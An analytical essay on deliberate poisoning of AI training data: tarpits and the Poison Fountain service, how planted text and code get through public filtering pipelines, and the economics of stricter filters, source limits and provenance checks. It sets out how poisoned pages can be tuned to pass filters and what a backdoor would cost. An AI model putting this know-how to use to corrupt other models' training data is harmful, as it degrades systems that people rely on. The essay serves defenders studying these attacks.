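Some people want their text to harm the models trained on it. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the tools these people use and followed the output into public datasets.

Crawler tarpits, such as Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are programs that trap crawlers in a maze of generated pages. Nepenthes strings words together according to which words follow each other in a sample text, so a short phrase can look normal even though the page as a whole makes no sense. Iocaine's pages have titles and links but no article. When Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler on a small ordinary site, it finished after 395 requests. On their own copy of Iocaine, they stopped it after 1,500 requests, with 5,053 addresses still to visit.

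Poison Fountain is a web service meant to damage the models themselves. It produces text and computer code that look normal but often contain errors. Website owners can set up their servers to pass a crawler's request to the service, which generates a new document for the crawler. One article described a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. Three researchers checked 322 documents by hand and found at least one error in 68% of them.

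Few people seem to be planting text. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that discussed some action against AI, of which only 151 concerned data poisoning. Artists' tools that alter images to disrupt training were much more popular. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the service's forum. But one developer can supply many websites, and each of the 11 new versions announced between February and June 2026 took effect without any action by website owners.

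The researchers found eight public sites that Reddit users had said were serving planted text, and looked for them in Common Crawl's monthly archives from January to June 2026.

| Source | Saved pages | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Five other sites | 0 | 0 |

The 704 saved pages are roughly one in 17 million of the pages Common Crawl saved in those months. All three sources belong to the people who built the tools, so the count is weak evidence of how many ordinary websites have installed them. It also leaves out two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which didn't appear in the Reddit posts. Common Crawl had saved another 4,353 distinct documents from those two sites.

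For Poison Fountain, 14 is a minimum. The service generates a new document for every request, so researchers couldn't find its output on other people's websites by searching for a repeated phrase. Each error the researchers confirmed by hand appeared only once in the 2,000 responses they had collected.

This also limits what a model can learn from the service. In the backdoor experiments, every planted document paired the same trigger with the same response. Poison Fountain's errors are all different, so reaching 250 documents has no special significance. The errors might still make a model slightly less accurate overall, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model to test this.

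### The page in FineWeb

A page in Common Crawl still has to pass a developer's filters. Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb, the public training collection in which Li and colleagues had counted state media, to find out whether any planted pages had passed. FineWeb's data ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so only pages from the Nepenthes maze could have been in it.

Common Crawl had saved 36 pages of the maze in the two crawls searched. A search of more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls found one of the 36. That page included the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's copy to the second.

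One nonsensical page among hundreds of millions won't harm a model, but it confirms that planted text can survive crawling and filtering. It also fits the researchers' simulation, in which about 3% of the saved maze pages passed FineWeb's filters. At that rate, about one of 36 pages would survive.

### What the pipelines keep

For the simulation, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt three public pipelines for web text (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM) and ran the tools' output through them, along with real pages for comparison.

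| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages | 5.6–6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw crawl, all pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw crawl, English pages only | 33.2% | 46.8% | Not given |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb and C4 kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of crawled pages overall, but only 28% of the crawled pages were in English, and both pipelines remove the rest. English pages are a fairer comparison. C4 kept a slightly larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of English pages, while FineWeb kept a much smaller share.

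Nearly all the removals behind FineWeb's lower figure came from one rule, which requires most words on a page to contain a letter and does not test for errors. Much of Poison Fountain's text fails this rule because it imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols. FineWeb removed genuine documentation even more often, keeping only 0.3% of it. Of the 27 hand-checked Poison Fountain texts that passed FineWeb, 23 contained errors, a slightly higher share than before filtering, but the sample is too small for the difference to mean much.

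DCLM kept only 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text, but it also kept only 0.2% of the raw crawl and 1.2% of the pages that FineWeb had already accepted. A developer who filtered this way could keep out almost all of Poison Fountain's text, but would lose almost everything else too.

Code passed filtering far more easily. StarCoder2, a public pipeline for program code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of real code from the code-sharing site GitHub. About two thirds of Poison Fountain's code contained errors, both before and after filtering. Most of it was grammatically valid, and it referred to nonexistent functions in Python's standard library about as rarely as real code did. In a typical error, a condition was reversed, so the program discarded a value it should have saved.

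The 93.6% figure applies only to code already in a public repository, because StarCoder2 takes its data from repositories, not web pages. Common Crawl's copies of Poison Fountain code would enter StarCoder2's pipeline only if someone uploaded the code to a public repository, which a tool called Slopinator already automates.

The main obstacle for Poison Fountain's text now seems to be getting crawled. Only four of its 14 documents in Common Crawl were text, and the other ten were code. At FineWeb's survival rate of 13%, crawlers would have to save about 1,900 text pages for 250 to pass the filters.

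### Why filters miss errors

A filter for billions of pages has to rely on checks that run quickly. The simplest ones count words, symbols and repeated lines. A sentence about a made-up baseball team can pass them because its words and punctuation are normal, and nothing in the sentence shows that the team doesn't exist.

The classifiers that give pages a quality score have a similar limitation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains that developers choose a collection of text they consider good, train a small program to tell it apart from ordinary web pages, and keep the pages that the program finds most similar to the collection. For one classifier that *GneissWeb* (2025) reuses, the good examples were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A clear but wrong explanation can closely resemble those examples.

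When Zhang and colleagues applied DCLM's classifier on its own, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text scored above the quality threshold, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages. The classifier also passed 89.7% of Iocaine's pages, which contain no articles. The full pipeline kept none of Iocaine's pages because DCLM's earlier rules removed them all before the classifier ran.

A page's style can change its filter score even when the content stays the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of an encyclopedia. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the rewritten pages passed a filter that would have rejected the originals.

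Planted comments also get past the filter more easily because it scores the whole page, and a comment is only a small part of it. In one of Graf and colleagues' simulations, a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia got through on a page that scored far above the threshold. Attackers would gain little by polishing their comments, perhaps because a single comment has so little effect on the page's score. The researchers had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but the survival rate didn't improve significantly.

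A page's layout can affect its survival more than its content does. Zhang and colleagues built their own version of the blogger's tarpit, filled it with meaningless text, and changed one layout feature at a time. One trivial change raised the tarpit's survival rate in FineWeb from 16.4% to 91.9%. The same feature mattered in C4 but not in DCLM, which rejected the pages either way. An attacker who knows which pipeline a developer uses can test pages against it beforehand, and the tools for public pipelines are free to download.

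Filters also failed to single out planted text that researchers already knew could change a model. Zhang and colleagues compared each planted document from three published poisoning attacks with its clean original. Survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and some planted versions survived more often than the clean ones. In one attack, for instance, the planted text replaced a brief refusal with a longer, fluent answer.

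A developer could ask a language model to look for errors instead. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the best model scored 0.57 against the human labels, while the humans scored 0.92 among themselves. Three models got the overall share of faulty documents about right but flagged different documents from the humans. The models fell short mainly on faulty logic and the misuse of real functions, because spotting either requires reading the whole document. The six included fairly small models such as GPT-5.4-mini. A stronger model might do better, but it would cost more to run on billions of pages.

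### Developers' private filters

All these survival rates come from public pipelines. Graf and colleagues used one, and Zhang and colleagues used four. C4, the oldest of the three web-text pipelines, kept the largest share of Poison Fountain's text. A commercial developer may filter more strictly, or it may keep more text because it wants rare subjects and languages. It may also block known tarpits by address, which works no matter how convincing their text is.

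Commercial crawlers are just as hard to study. They may run scripts, which Common Crawl doesn't, and so collect comments and articles that it misses. Their operators don't publish lists of what they save, so outsiders can't repeat the search for Poison Fountain in OpenAI's or Anthropic's data. The 0.13% estimate covers one public archive and one public set of filters, and the figure for a private pipeline could be considerably higher or lower.

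## How do stricter filters change what it pays to produce?

A stricter filter rejects more planted text, but it also changes what people find worth planting. Some adversaries stop, some write documents that score better, and some just pay more. A simple rule describes the choice. An adversary gains by producing a document if

V > c / s

where V is what one included document is worth to the adversary, c is the cost of one attempt, and s is the survival rate. The right-hand side is the average cost of an included document, because someone with a survival rate of 10% needs about ten attempts for each success. (For comments on other people's pages, s should be the whole inclusion probability, since the comment also has to get posted and crawled.) At the 0.13% that Graf and colleagues estimated, a comment that costs a tenth of a cent to post would cost about 77 cents per included copy.

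The table uses invented numbers. A seller values an included document at $0.05, a marketer at $5 and a sponsored influence operation at $50.

| Threshold | Cost of one attempt | Survival rate | Cost of an included document | Who still produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | $0.001 | 50% | $0.002 | All three |
| Medium | $0.02 | 10% | $0.20 | Marketer and operation |
| Strict | $0.50 | 2% | $25 | Operation only |

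Attempts cost more under the stricter thresholds because the adversary has to write better documents. If sellers produce most of the bad text, the medium threshold removes most of the volume. But no threshold in the table stops the sponsored operation. The 250 documents that gave Souly's models a backdoor would cost 50 cents under the loose threshold and $6,250 under the strict one, but even $6,250 is about 0.1% of Clock Tower X's original $6 million contract.

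Stricter filters do more to deter belief manipulation, because it takes more text. Five thousand short documents would cost $125,000 under the strict threshold, and later training might remove most of their effect. A small company would probably gain more by spending that money on getting cited through retrieval, which training-data filters don't affect.

An adversary can also ignore the higher standard and keep submitting cheap text. If each document costs a tenth of a cent and one in 10,000 passes the strict filter, each included document costs $10, less than the $25 for careful writing. Careful writing becomes cheaper only if fewer than one in 25,000 of the cheap documents pass. Real filters may be far less strict than that. DCLM, the strictest of the public web-text pipelines that Zhang and colleagues tested, still kept 2% of the nonsense pages from the Nepenthes tarpit.

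The rule leaves out some practical complications. A backdoor may need all its documents to work, so the first hundred could be worth nothing on their own. An adversary may not know the survival rate. One who finds a style that passes the filter can also reuse it at little extra cost.

### Unread books

Strategic classification is the study of how people respond to such rules. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children with more books at home tend to do better at school. If a school chose students by the number of books they had at home, parents would soon buy "an attic full of unread books".

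In the paper's model, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A second player, Contestant, sees the rule and can change their features, at a cost, before Jury judges them. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection is worth −1, so a change that turns rejection into acceptance is worthwhile if it costs less than 2. Jury wants to judge people by their original features, so it has to anticipate these changes when it chooses the rule.

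Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school wants families with at least 100 books, that a book costs $10, and that every family will spend up to $200 to get in. If the school sets the cutoff at 100, families with only 80 books can buy the other 20 and get in. If it sets the cutoff at 120, families with 100 books can afford the extra 20, but families with 99 can't afford the 21 they need. The school then admits exactly the families it wants, although those with fewer than 120 books have to buy more just to qualify.

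Hardt and colleagues prove that when costs have roughly this simple form, an efficient algorithm can get Jury as close as it likes to the best possible result. With more complicated costs, even approximating the best rule can be computationally intractable. They also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, estimating how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of sending the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the cost estimates were quite wrong and only a little gaming took place.

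This suggests filters should rely on features that adversaries can't easily give up. Public filters for training data mostly measure things like punctuation, word counts and style, which a language model can easily change.

Raising the cutoff also works less well for web text than for school places, because most genuine writers aren't trying to get into a training dataset. Someone who writes about repairing bicycles for other cyclists gains nothing from being included and won't rewrite the page to suit a filter, but a marketer will. In the school example, this is as if families with 100 to 119 books had never heard of the cutoff. The school would reject them all, while anyone with a bigger budget than the school had assumed could still buy a place.

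### Improvement or imitation?

Some adaptation can be useful, though Hardt and colleagues treat all of it as gaming. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes improvement, which changes the quality the rule is meant to predict, from gaming, which changes only the prediction. A publisher who starts checking facts is improving, while one who has a chatbot restate the same claims in the style of an encyclopedia is gaming the filter.

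Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2019 that a simple linear scoring rule can lead people to put their effort into real improvement, according to *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026).

Whether stricter filters change what it pays to produce depends on the costs of manipulation and improvement. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a choice between manipulation, which is cheap but might fail, and improvement, which is expensive but certain to work. People just below the threshold choose manipulation, and if improvement costs enough, so does everyone else who acts at all. Moving the threshold changes who acts but not this pattern, so a stricter threshold alone wouldn't turn imitators into better writers.

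Web text probably fits the case where improvement is expensive. Language models have made it extremely cheap to imitate good text, but interviewing people or testing ten vacuum cleaners still takes time. And a propagandist can't correct a false claim without defeating the purpose of publishing it.

### Should developers publish their filters?

Public filters let adversaries test their pages in advance. An adversary could, for example, run pages through the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which scores how educational a page is, and keep the ones that score best. Zhang and colleagues found that the classifier gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for text already in FineWeb.

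But Graf's and Zhang's teams could discover such weaknesses only because the pipelines were public.

Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy isn't a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who must estimate a hidden rule from examples. Estimating the rule is easier with loans than with training data, because applicants know whether they got the loan, while the owner of a web page usually can't find out whether a commercial developer kept the page. Secrecy may therefore protect a training filter better than it protects a credit score.

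Hiding a filter's rule can also backfire. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who don't know the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, like students who aim for last year's admission cutoff. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when people give more weight to old rules. When γ is 0.9, the factor is about ten. Under other conditions, the factor depends on how many different starting points people can make look the same. For web pages that number could be very large, because a language model can make almost any text look like an encyclopedia article.

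These are worst-case results, and the decision-maker in the model learns the right answer after every decision, which a developer filtering billions of pages almost never does. The paper still undermines the assumption that a hidden filter must be safer, but it doesn't show that developers should publish everything.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and its error rates but keep the current blocklist and exact thresholds private. Google did something similar with *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011), which listed 23 questions for publishers to ask themselves, such as whether they would trust an article's information or give the site their credit card number. Google withheld the actual ranking signals because "we don't want folks to game our search results".

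### Panda and Demand Media

That guidance followed Panda, a change to Google's search rankings that is fairly close to a real test of the threshold model. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced it on February 24. Panda was meant to demote sites that copied others' content or added little of their own, and it noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States, where Google launched it first. In April, Google (2011) extended it to English-language users worldwide and began to use data on which sites people had blocked.

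Demand Media was the best-known company that critics called a content farm. Its software turned popular searches into assignments for freelancers, who earned an average of $15 to $20 per story (Mangalindan, 2011, *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?*). The company's own sites, such as eHow, brought in $13.45 per thousand page views in 2010, so an article needed roughly 1,100 to 1,500 views to cover the writer's fee.

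The first round of Panda reportedly spared the company, but the April round hit eHow. Estimates of the damage vary a lot:

| Who measured it | What they measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sistrix | eHow's visibility in Google's results | Down 66% |
| Hitwise | Google traffic to Demand Media's sites | Down 40% (eHow down 29%) |
| Demand Media | Visits from search engines | Down 20% |
| Demand Media | eHow's page views | Down 12% |
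| comScore | eHow's US visitors, March 2011 to September 2013 | Down 34% |

Demand Media called the Sistrix figure "significantly overstated", according to Adweek's *Demand Media*. Visibility also differs from visits, since people reach a site through other search engines, links and bookmarks too. The Hitwise figures, from Search Engine Land's *Hitwise Data Pegs Panda Impact On Demand Media Sites At 40%*, are also outside estimates. Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons* gives the comScore figures as 70.5 million and 46.3 million visitors. They cover two and a half years in which Google made many other changes.

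Demand Media's revenue didn't fall with eHow's traffic, at least at first. *DMD FY2011 10-K* (2012), the company's annual report, shows that total revenue rose from $253 million in 2010 to $325 million in 2011. Some of that came from selling domain names, but content revenue alone rose 34% to $205 million, and page views on the company's own sites rose 26%. Revenue held up partly because most of the harm to eHow's revenue came in the second half of the year, and partly because the company had other sites and had bought several businesses.

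Content revenue reached $246 million in 2012, stayed about the same in 2013, and then fell sharply. Under a narrower definition the company adopted after spinning off its domain business, content revenue fell from $195 million in 2013 to $137 million in 2014 and $74 million in 2015.

Panda can't explain all of this. Google made further changes in 2013 that together reduced Demand Media's search traffic more than the earlier ones had. In 2014, visits fell by only 1%, but revenue per visit fell by 29%, mainly because ads paid less and more readers were on phones, where ads earn less. In 2015, visits fell by 16%, partly because Demand Media had removed more than two million of its own articles. There is no similar company that Google's changes left unaffected, so nobody can say how Demand Media would have done without Panda.

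Panda's effect on what the company produced looks clearer. Freelancers told Mangalindan that assignments on offer had dropped from tens of thousands a day to 500 or fewer. They were unhappy with the company, which didn't comment, but Demand Media confirmed the direction of the change in its annual report, where it said it had cut its spending on content and might publish fewer short articles on eHow and more video and longer pieces. The threshold model predicts roughly this, because fewer short articles are worth $15 when each one brings in fewer readers.

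Google warned that Panda could also lower a whole site's ranking because of its weak pages, a penalty that most filters for training data lack. This gives a publisher a reason to delete bad pages, because they reduce traffic to its good ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter*, eHow suffered because it had several articles on the same subjects, such as how to spot a fake Rolex. An AI developer could copy this penalty, which would work much like a seller's forfeited deposit, by checking a random sample of each site's pages and lowering the whole site's score if the sample is bad.

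The same approach would probably achieve less today than Panda did. At Demand Media's 2010 rate, an article that costs one cent to generate pays for itself after a single view, so it might stay profitable even if it lost most of its readers. Demand Media was also a listed company with well-known sites, whereas an anonymous content farm can abandon a demoted site and start another.

### What strict filters throw away

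Each time a filter gets stricter, it also removes more genuine text. FineWeb's rules, for example, removed almost all the real technical documentation. The people who write manuals have little reason to make them look more like magazine articles. A developer can collect documentation separately, but must first notice that it is missing.

Writing in dialect is probably also at risk of being filtered out. The tools behind Olmo 3 keep a page only if a classifier scores it as more than 65% likely to be English and it contains at least two very common English words. A page in Scots, or one that switches between English and Tagalog, might fail. Quality classifiers could remove even more dialect writing if the good examples they were trained on contain very little of it. Neither Graf's nor Zhang's team measured how much dialect writing the filters remove.

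In a language with little text online, a strict filter can leave so few genuine pages that a sponsor could supply much of what remains. Suppose a language has 50,000 genuine web pages and the strict threshold from the invented example keeps 2% of them, or 1,000 pages. A sponsor with $25,000 could add another 1,000 at $25 each and supply half of the model's training text in that language. A loose filter would be even worse, because the same money would buy 12.5 million documents. Strictness helps in this example, but the developer ends up with very little genuine text and still has a serious propaganda problem.

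### Limits on each source

Other measures don't depend on judging the text at all. One is to limit how many documents a dataset takes from any one site. If a new site costs D to set up and the developer accepts at most K documents from it, the cost of an included document becomes

c / s + D / K

If each site costs $10, an invented figure, a limit of 100 documents per site adds 10 cents to the cost of each document. The seller who values a document at 5 cents would then stop even under the loose threshold, and the developer wouldn't have to reject any manuals for containing too many numbers. The marketer would continue until the limit fell to two documents per site. With a limit of ten, a saboteur could still get 250 documents for about $250.

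Source limits mainly deter people who depend on volume, such as sellers, content farms and some influence operations. Under a limit of 100 pages per site, the Pravda network's 97 sites could have supplied at most 9,700 pages, about a quarter of what Common Crawl held from the English-language site alone. Limits don't stop comments planted on thousands of other people's sites. They also need exceptions for sites like Wikipedia, and adversaries will try to get their text onto those sites.

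For now, the case for limits rests on arithmetic, because neither Graf's team nor Zhang's tested them. There is some evidence that removing duplicates has a related effect. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the blogger's tarpit served one of its pages under 13 different addresses, and deduplication removed most of what Common Crawl had saved from that tarpit. But deduplication removed only 16 of the 525 pages saved from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain, which generate new text for each address or request.

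### Who published it, and for how long?

Provenance checks examine who published a page and what else they have published. They work best against anonymous content farms and cheap sellers, who would have to build a reputation or buy an expired domain that already has one. Openly state-run media would pass because their publisher is known, but the developer could still decide how much of their text to include.

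There is some evidence that developers could do this with little effort in the easy cases. TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda sites by address. All three sources of planted text in Zhang and colleagues' main Common Crawl count had appeared in public Reddit posts, so a developer who read those posts could have blocked the sources without judging the text. But the researchers found the sources through Reddit, so this isn't evidence that developers could as easily block saboteurs who keep quiet.

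Accepting only established publishers would exclude a lot of good text, and many of those publishers no longer want to be crawled. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that over 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4 became fully off-limits to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024.

Waiting before including new data is most useful against planted comments and vandalism, because it gives moderators and editors time to find and remove them. If moderators deleted half the remaining planted comments each week, a four-week delay would leave one in sixteen, and each included comment would cost the marketer sixteen times as much. The best evidence is for Wikipedia snapshots, where Carlini and colleagues estimate that even a one-day delay would keep out most of the bad edits that now get through.

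Waiting doesn't by itself remove text from a site that the adversary owns, but it gives researchers time to identify the site. VIGINUM, for example, exposed the Pravda network long before most of the network's English-language pages reached Common Crawl. A developer who checked its data against such reports before training could have left those pages out. Waiting makes the model's knowledge slightly older, though retrieval can supply recent news.

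Developers could also compare two snapshots of a page and keep only text that appears in both. This would catch last-minute Wikipedia edits and some cases where the new owner of an expired domain has replaced its content. It might also expose Poison Fountain, whose public feed returns newly generated text even when a crawler requests robots.txt. Real documentation also changes, but it rarely becomes a completely different document between visits.

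The comparison has to allow for ordinary edits, or it would discard harmless pages just as exact hashes discarded harmless images. An article that a marketer or propagandist leaves up unchanged for years would pass any such comparison.

### Checking facts and running code

Zhang and colleagues recommend checking what documents claim and what code does, to catch saboteurs, whose text has to be wrong to do damage. Their hand-checked sample of Poison Fountain's output shows how much work this would take. Only 42% of the text documents stated a made-up fact, so even a perfect fact-checker would miss more than half of them. Faulty logic was more common, at 63%, and finding it means following the whole argument.

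Simple code checks would do worse. One is to test whether a program tries to load software libraries that don't exist or that the checker can't find. Poison Fountain's code failed this test 3% of the time, compared with 10% for real code in a public collection, so the test would remove a larger share of the genuine code than of the sabotage. Running the programs would reveal more, but a program with a reversed condition often runs without errors. Catching the mistake requires knowing what the program was supposed to do, and most code on the web doesn't come with tests.

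A developer could still afford such checks for the smaller datasets it uses late in training. They would be least useful against marketers. "Citroen is more reliable than Renault" might be false, true for some models and years, or just an opinion. A fact-checker that rejected every such sentence would also reject most car reviews.
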